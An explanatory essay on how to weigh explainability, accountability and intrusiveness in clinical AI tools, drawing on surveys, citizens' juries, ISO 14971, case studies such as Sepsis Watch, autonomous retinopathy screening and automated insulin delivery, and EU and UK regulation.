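Guhan, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Developer Insights into Designing AI-Based Computer Perception Tools*, interviewed 20 developers of software that detects signs of mental or neurological illness from sensors. The developers had four main priorities: explaining outputs and putting them in context, fitting the tool into existing clinical work, customising it, but not too much, and innovating while staying close to established medicine. One developer wanted software to show which variables had contributed most to a prediction and how certain it was. Neither accountability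 nor intrusiveness is among the four priorities, although the interviewers asked about privacy and data security.

The developers also said they want tools to reveal things that clinicians do not already know, but they expect clinicians to distrust results that differ too much from what they are used to.

Mental health clinicians seem less interested in explanations. Fischer, Mann and colleagues (2025), in *AI for mental health*, interviewed eight clinicians and surveyed another 45, mostly psychiatrists and psychotherapists. Asked what a prediction tool should show, 73% of those surveyed rated suicide risk as very important, and 64% rated symptom severity that way. Only 18% gave that rating to treatment recommendations, and 16% to graphs showing how a patient's symptoms are connected. Fischer and colleagues conclude that clinicians put prediction and monitoring ahead of interpretability.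 The evidence for this is thin, because a clinician could dislike symptom graphs and still want a reason for a prediction, such as "four hours' sleep on three of the last five nights".

The clinicians also wanted predictions to be about 80% accurate before trusting them. The invented relapse monitor, which flags 1,070 of a clinic's 10,000 patients, would meet that threshold. It classifies 8,990 patients (89.9%) correctly, but only 7.5% of those it flags are about to relapse. Designers would learn more by asking clinicians how many false alarms they would tolerate for each true one. Fischer and colleagues regard the 80% figure as intuitive, since 44% of those surveyed had no formal knowledge of AI.

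Few of these clinicians saw privacy as a major obstacle to using AI, but most of the people with psychosis whom Eisner and colleagues interviewed raised concerns about it. A company that consulted only clinicians would probably underrate intrusiveness.

### Accuracy against explanation

Members of the public have voted directly on how to trade accuracy against explainability. In a citizens' jury, ordinary people hear expert witnesses, deliberate and answer a policy question. *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (van der Veer, Riste and colleagues, 2021) reports on two such juries in Manchester and Coventry, each with 18 members who met for five days. In four situations, the jurors chose among three imaginary AI systems, with the more accurate systems less able to explain their decisions.

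| Situation | Full explanation, less accurate than experts | Partial explanation, as accurate as experts | No explanation, more accurate than experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stroke | 0 votes | 5 | 31 |
| Kidney transplants | 1 | 2 | 33 |
| Recruitment | 7 | 20 | 9 |
| Criminal justice | 15 | 13 | 8 |

The jurors overwhelmingly preferred accuracy over explainability in health care but not elsewhere. Their kidney vote is striking because Babic and colleagues argue that hospitals should use interpretable models when they ration treatment. Jurors worried about wasting a kidney on a poor match. One group compared receiving a kidney to winning the lottery, where nobody needs to know the order in which the balls came up. But a patient who is still waiting has more reason than a recipient to ask how kidneys are allocated. In the kidney scenario, 13 of the 36 jurors said it was at least fairly important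 for the individual to receive an explanation.

In surveys, patients often favor explainability over accuracy. *Toward trustworthy healthcare AI* describes a survey of dermatology patients by Haggenmüller and colleagues in which explainability accounted for 26.6% of the importance that patients gave to a tool's features, and diagnostic accuracy for 20.6%. Among patients who had used AI before, the figures were 29.5% and 16.0%. In *Multinational Attitudes Toward AI in Health Care and Diagnostics Among Hospital Patients*, a survey of more than 12,000 patients, about 70% preferred explainable AI even if it was slightly less accurate.

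The method may account for part of this disagreement. The dermatology survey was a conjoint survey, which asks people to compare products that differ in several features at once and works out from their choices how much each feature matters. Researchers usually calculate the importance of a feature as

importance = (value of its best level − value of its worst level) ÷ sum of these differences for all features

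The result depends on which levels the survey offers. Suppose a patient values a full explanation as much as ten extra percentage points of accuracy. If the survey offers tools that are 85% to 95% accurate, explanation and accuracy each receive 50% of the importance. If it offers tools that are 60% to 95% accurate, accuracy receives 35 ÷ 45, or 78%, although the patient's preferences have not changed. Accuracy is easy to give up when a survey asks about a slight loss, but hard to give up when the choice is between a system that performs better than experts and one that performs worse, as it was for the juries.

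Asking about a third factor can also change what people seem to care about. *Population Preferences for Performance and Explainability of Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* (Ploug, Sundby and colleagues, 2021) reports a conjoint survey in Denmark that included who makes the final decision. Respondents gave almost half of the weight to a physician keeping final responsibility and about a quarter to explainability. A designer who asks only about accuracy and explanation may therefore miss what people want most.

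Ipsos' *New research finds accuracy and oversight are public's top priorities* reports on public workshops held in Britain in 2026. The 78 participants generally expected a tool to be at least as good as the relevant clinician would be with enough time. They put safety before speed and saw human oversight as an important safeguard, particularly for diagnosis. Carter, Aquino and colleagues (2024) found a similar attitude in an Australian citizens' jury of 30 people, who welcomed clinical AI provided strong governance was in place.

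Some of these answers are minimum standards that people will not trade for anything else, such as "at least as good as the clinician". Traceability is another for the 41.6% of patients in the dermatology survey who said they would not rely on AI if neither they nor their clinician could trace how it reached a decision. An average weight for explainability hides the views of people who would refuse the tool altogether.

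### What people choose in use

What people say they want from a tool also does not fully predict what they will use. One developer told Guhan and colleagues that physicians talk about very high performance but adopt tools that fit their routine. In this developer's experience, physicians are very likely to adopt a tool that performs slightly worse than a human but saves a lot of time, and unlikely to adopt an excellent one that slows them down. This is one person's impression, but it matches what happened in hospitals where staff ignored accurate alerts.

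Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues (2023), in *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, watched 24 intensive care clinicians use software that recommends treatment for sepsis. Explanations made the clinicians more confident and improved their opinion of the software, but did not appear to change how often they followed it. Many followed only part of a recommendation. For example, a clinician might give the recommended fluids but hold back the drug that raises blood pressure. A designer who counted only agreements would miss this, and nobody has tested whether following only part of a recommendation is safe.

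Patients may also prefer a different tool from the one they say is most trustworthy. For a master's thesis, *Designing Adaptive Explainable Interfaces for Agentic Health Assistants*, Kaars Sijpesteijn (2026) asked 11 people to try three versions of a health assistant. Some described the most complex version as the most trustworthy in theory, but they preferred one that began with what to do next, gave a brief reason and kept the detailed evidence for anyone who asked. The sample is too small to settle the matter, but the result is a good reason to test a prototype before acting on a survey.

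### Adding up weighted scores

Once designers know what people want, they need a way to choose between designs. One method is to score each design on each requirement, multiply each score by a weight that reflects its importance, and add the results. With weights w and scores s,

total = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + w₃s₃

Suppose a clinic is choosing a relapse monitor and gives explainability a weight of 0.4, and accountability and low intrusiveness 0.3 each. It scores each design from 0 to 10 on each criterion, and a high score for low intrusiveness means the tool intrudes little. Design A gives clear reasons and keeps the data on the patient's phone, but it has no named owner and saves no logs. Design B is mediocre on all three criteria.

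| | Explainability (0.4) | Accountability (0.3) | Low intrusiveness (0.3) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design A | 9 | 2 | 8 | 3.6 + 0.6 + 2.4 = 6.6 |
| Design B | 6 | 6 | 6 | 2.4 + 1.8 + 1.8 = 6.0 |

Design A wins because it scores 1.2 points lower than B on accountability, but 1.2 higher on explainability and 0.6 higher on low intrusiveness. An advantage of this method is that anyone who disagrees with the choice can point to the weight or score they would change.

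Small changes to the weights or scores would reverse this result, however. If the clinic raised the weight of accountability from 0.3 to 0.4 and reduced the other two in proportion, B would win. B would also win if a second assessor gave A's explanations a 7 instead of a 9. Because people disagree so much about the importance of explanations, a clinic could find a credible survey to support either design.

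More seriously, the sum allows strength on one requirement to offset weakness on another. If design A sends a patient to hospital by mistake, she may receive an excellent explanation of why the alert went off, but that does not help enough if nobody has the duty to correct the mistake or the records to investigate it.

### Minimum standards first

The alternative is to set a minimum for each requirement, reject every design that falls below any of them, and only then choose the best of the rest. If the clinic sets a minimum of 5 for accountability, it has to reject design A despite its higher total.

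Instead of settling for B, the clinic can ask A's developer to correct the fault. Suppose the developer appoints an owner and starts keeping logs, which raises accountability from 2 to 5. The logs hold personal data, so low intrusiveness falls from 8 to 6. The developer also replaces its freely worded explanations with standard ones that it can reproduce in an inquiry, and explainability falls from 9 to 8. The new total is 3.2 + 1.5 + 1.8, or 6.5. The revised design ranks below the original A by weighted sum alone, but it is the best available once the minimum is applied.

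Minimum standards have drawbacks. If the minimum is 5.0, a design that scores 4.9 fails, although the scores are rough judgements. A developer may also do just enough to pass. If every available tool fails, patients are left with ordinary care, which may be worse than an imperfect tool. The clinic should therefore score ordinary care as well. It might also score poorly on explainability, for example when a psychiatrist relies on a hunch that a patient is relapsing.

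For high-stakes tools, the second method is still better, as long as the clinic reserves it for the few things that other merits cannot make up for. A good candidate is having a named person who can switch the tool off, rather than a readable display. The example also leaves out accuracy, which the juries and workshops put first. The clinic needs a minimum for accuracy too, ideally defined by benefit to patients, because a tool that helps nobody does not justify any intrusion, however well explained and accountable it is.

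The minimum requirements should depend on what the tool does. For a monitoring tool, the clinic might require that a nurse can see enough information to check an alert. For a tool that acts directly on a patient, an explanation of each output may come too late to help, so it makes more sense to require tested limits, a way to stop the tool and a company that answers for the tool's errors.

### Hazard analysis

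Makers of medical devices already use something like the second method. Under ISO 14971, the international standard for managing the risks of medical devices, a manufacturer defines what the device is for and how people might foreseeably misuse it, lists the hazards, and estimates how likely each is to cause harm and how severe the harm would be. It then compares these risks with limits set in advance, reduces those that are too high, and keeps collecting evidence after the device goes on sale.

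Suppose an insulin pump's glucose sensor reads too high on one night in 1,000, and on one in 50 of those nights the pump gives enough extra insulin to cause a dangerous fall in glucose. Each patient's risk is then 1 in 50,000 per night. If 100,000 people use the pump, even this small risk means it will harm about two of them every night.

ISO 14971 sets an order for reducing risks. The manufacturer should first try to make the design itself safer, for example by capping the dose. If that is not enough, it should add protective measures such as an alarm. Warnings and training come last. This order is a useful argument against relying on a disclaimer or a warning deep in a manual. The standard also requires the manufacturer to check whether a safety measure creates new risks. For instance, patients may learn to ignore an alarm that goes off too often.

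ISO 14971 lets manufacturers set their own criteria for acceptable risk. If a risk exceeds those criteria and the manufacturer cannot practicably reduce it, the device may still go ahead when evidence shows that its medical benefits outweigh that risk. An attractive app or a clear explanation does not count as a medical benefit, so this test differs from a weighted sum, in which either could offset the risk.

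Hazard analysis also covers the three requirements unevenly. The standard defines harm as injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. A confusing display counts as a hazard if it could lead a nurse to give the wrong dose. But a monitor that reveals a patient's love life to a clinic may injure nobody, so a manufacturer could follow the standard and still build a very intrusive tool.

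### Sepsis Watch

Duke University's hospital in North Carolina uses a sepsis warning system called Sepsis Watch, whose developers decided not to explain the model's scores. In *The Human Body is a Black Box* (2020), Sendak, Futoma and colleagues, who built and studied the system, write that experts often disagree about whether a patient has sepsis, nobody fully understands how it develops, and American rules promote the same treatment whatever the cause. They therefore chose a deep learning model. In tests on the hospital's past data, it detected more cases early than any method they compared it with.

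The hospital had already tried an alert in patients' electronic records. For some high-risk patients it went off more than 100 times a day, and staff dismissed 86% of the notifications. With Sepsis Watch, specialist nurses watch the scores on a tablet and phone the emergency doctor about each high-risk patient. At the chosen threshold, about four in five of these calls were about patients who did not have sepsis. The doctor decides whether to treat. The nurse then tracks each treated patient until the recommended steps are complete, because staff believed that most failures came from poor follow-up rather than missed cases.

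Nurses found it hard to phone a doctor with only a score, so they began reading the patient's record first to prepare for the doctor's questions, although nobody had told them to. Sendak and colleagues conclude that a model's outputs do not need an explanation but clinical decisions do, and that connecting outputs to decisions takes considerable work. In effect, the hospital paid nurses to provide explanations instead of getting them from the model. However, a nurse who searches a record for signs of sepsis may find some that had nothing to do with the score, and so make a false alarm sound convincing.

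The team put more effort into accountability. It gave staff a one-page "Model Facts" sheet, modelled on drug labels, which states that the model is not interpretable, warns against using it in intensive care without further testing, and says when to stop using it. A committee of hospital leaders met every month, and an outside board monitored safety. The team also discussed switching the system off if it missed its targets. The hospital had built the tool itself, which helped because nobody could blame an outside vendor. A hospital that buys its software would have to get the same commitments written into its contract.

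The results are encouraging but incomplete. The model scored 0.94 on six months of later emergency visits, where 1 is a perfect ranking. According to the fact sheet, the nurses' workflow helped staff complete the recommended treatment steps more often. Neither finding shows that fewer patients died, and the clinical trial was still unfinished when the paper appeared. The developers were also studying their own system. The approach took two and a half years and a new full-time post, so a smaller hospital might copy the opaque model without the staff who made it usable.

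### Autonomous retinopathy screening

In primary care clinics, LumineticsCore examines photographs of the retina and reports whether an adult with diabetes has more than mild diabetic retinopathy. No nurse or doctor interprets the result. Patients with a positive result go to an eye specialist, and the others return for another test in a year. The developer made the system safe enough to work autonomously mainly by limiting it to this narrow task.

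The main trial, published by Michael Abràmoff and colleagues in 2018, tested 900 people with diabetes at ten American primary care sites. The system detected 87.2% of those with the condition and correctly cleared 90.7% of those without it. At those rates, if 200 of every 1,000 patients had the condition, the system would find about 174, miss 26 and send 74 others to a specialist unnecessarily. For most patients a false alarm means an extra appointment, but someone who is wrongly cleared may go a year without treatment.

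The patient receives a result and a next step instead of a detailed account of the calculation, but in return it is fairly clear who should answer for a wrong result. The company accepts liability for the system's performance, so a family doctor who cannot read retinal photographs does not have to defend a reading she never made. This promise is most useful when the clinic has followed the label's instructions. Saenz and colleagues, who include Abràmoff, the company's founder, note that AI developers may buy insurance, limit what they owe to hospitals or ask hospitals to cover claims that are the hospital's fault, so patients and clinics should read the contract as well as the company's promise.

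The design also limits which conditions the system checks for. An eye specialist might notice glaucoma during the same visit, but this system does not look for it. A patient who gets a negative result could easily conclude that her eyes are healthy.

The strongest argument for the system is that many people with diabetes never have the examination. In 2024 Risa Wolf and colleagues reported a randomised trial of 164 young people with diabetes. All of those offered the AI test at their diabetes clinic completed an eye examination within six months, compared with 22% of those referred to an eye specialist. Longer studies would be needed to find out whether the test saved their sight, but the gain in access was large, and requiring a specialist to approve each result might have prevented it.

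### Automated insulin delivery

Nobody can review an automated insulin system's doses one by one, so its designers rely on limits. One widely used system, Control-IQ, predicts the patient's glucose 30 minutes ahead. It gives more insulin when predicted glucose is high, less when predicted glucose is low, and stops background delivery when predicted glucose is below a set level. If the pump loses contact with the sensor for long enough, it returns to a rate the patient and clinic programmed.

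Insulin pumps follow relatively simple rules fixed beforehand, so Saenz and colleagues do not count them as AI. Because the rules are simple, engineers can test how they behave when a sensor fails, and a clinician can explain the main limits to a patient before she goes home. But the rules also make treatment slower and more cautious. Insulin takes time to work, and a system that is not allowed to give a large dose quickly cannot fully control the rise in glucose after a meal, so patients usually have to tell the pump when they are about to eat.

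In 2019, Sue Brown and colleagues published a six-month trial of Control-IQ with 168 people who had type 1 diabetes. Among patients who used the system, the share of the day spent in the target glucose range rose from 61% to 71%. In the comparison group, who used a sensor and a pump without automatic control, it stayed at 59%. The difference between the groups was about 2.6 hours a day. Nobody in either group had severe low glucose, but one person using the system developed ketoacidosis, a dangerous condition caused by a lack of insulin, after a problem with the pump's infusion set.

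These limits can also make a system more intrusive. An early commercial system often asked for finger-prick checks and left automatic mode when its readings were uncertain, and many people stopped using that mode. Safeguards don't protect patients who stop using them, so designers have to count abandoned devices among the drawbacks of caution.

None of the three designs explains each output to the person it affects. Sepsis Watch relies on staff to catch errors. Retinopathy screening relies on a narrow task and a company that is accountable for it, and the pump relies on limits that apply before a dose reaches the patient. Explanations would probably help most in Sepsis Watch, because a nurse has time to read them and a doctor can still change the decision.

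### The EU AI Act

Hospitals and developers can set their own minimum standards, but they may set them low. The EU's AI Act sets some legal minimums for high-risk systems. High-risk systems include most AI that is a medical device, or a safety component of one, if the device needs an independent assessment before sale.

Article 13 of the EU AI Act requires developers to make a high-risk system transparent enough for a hospital to interpret its output and use it appropriately. Developers must supply instructions that state the system's accuracy, limits and foreseeable risks. Article 12 requires the system to record events automatically. Under Article 14, the people who oversee the system must be able to understand its limits, watch for automation bias, override its output and stop it.

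None of this requires an inherently interpretable model. A tool like Sepsis Watch could arguably comply with Article 13, because staff get a fact sheet on what the score means and when to distrust it. Article 86 gives people the right to an explanation of an AI system's role in some decisions that significantly affect them. But it covers only a separate list of uses, including emergency patient triage and public authorities' decisions about eligibility for health services. Most AI medical devices are classed as high-risk for a different reason, so the Act does not give their patients this right.

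The Act also contains little about how closely a health tool may monitor a patient. European data protection law covers more of this, since it requires organisations to collect only the personal data they need. A developer therefore has to check both laws and the medical device rules to find the minimum requirements for explainability, accountability and intrusiveness.

These duties, which were due to apply from August 2026 for the listed uses and August 2027 for products such as medical devices, have also been delayed. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) reports that the EU has moved the dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. In December 2025, the European Commission also proposed regulating AI in medical devices mainly through device law instead of applying the Act's high-risk duties directly. The delay gives developers more time to prepare,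 and the proposal may spare them from having to prove the same thing twice. Meanwhile, patients have to rely on existing device and data protection law. The separate duty to tell chatbot users that they are talking to AI has applied since 2 August 2026.

### Staged authorisation in the UK

Britain may let some AI tools reach patients under closer supervision before their developers have all the evidence. The National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare recommended this in September 2026 to the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), which regulates medical devices. According to *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint*, new models would at first work within tight limits and receive fuller authorisation if they performed well in practice. The commission also wants the MHRA to monitor AI devices throughout their working lives, let the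 public search for safety information about them, and have stronger enforcement powers.

HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility* suggests that the first stage could take place at hospitals that have shown they are ready to manage AI. Contracts between manufacturers and health care providers would state who controls which risks, so that frontline staff are not left with all the responsibility once a tool is in use. The health department would work with other organisations to ensure patients have redress when their care falls below a reasonable standard. These proposals address accountability more directly than a general call for human oversight, because they give the manufacturer and the hospital duties that staff can cite.

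Like Utah's prescribing pilots, staged authorisation begins with a small stage that can reveal common mistakes but not rare ones. If a tool seriously harms one patient in 2,000, there is a 61% chance that none of the first 1,000 patients will be seriously harmed. The regulator would need about 6,000 patients for a 95% chance of seeing at least one case. Monitoring after full authorisation is therefore essential, and developers should build in limits wherever a rare error could kill.

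An average can also hide harm to a particular group. In the foreword to MHRA's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (2026), the commission's leaders say they considered the effects of AI on everyone, not only the majority. The public workshops likewise concluded that AI should not lead to worse care for any group. This is another minimum standard, and a sepsis model that helps most patients but raises far more false alarms for people over 69 might fail it. A regulator would have to decide whether to compare each group's results with those of other patients or with the care the group receives now. Comparing them with current care makes more sense if the aim is to avoid leaving anyone worse off.

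Minimum standards have no effect on tools that avoid the assessment. According to HTN, the commission is concerned that many manufacturers place their own AI software in Class I, the lowest risk class, so regulators know little about its risks and benefits. The commission wants a classification system that better reflects clinical risk. Without one, a company could avoid the learner stage by describing its product as low-risk.

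The public seems willing to wait for such checks. In a poll by King's Health Partners (2026), 76% of people said AI tools used in patient care should have official approval even if this slowed their adoption, while 17% thought doctors should be free to choose tools without it. However, answering a poll does not require anyone to give up a treatment that might help them now.

The recommendations are not yet binding. When the commission published them on 10 September, the government and the MHRA said they would consider them and respond formally in due course. They will have to specify in that response who pays for monitoring AI. Jennifer Dixon, chief executive of the Health Foundation, the commission's research partner, said the real test would be whether the NHS has the capacity and skills to monitor AI at the scale now needed.
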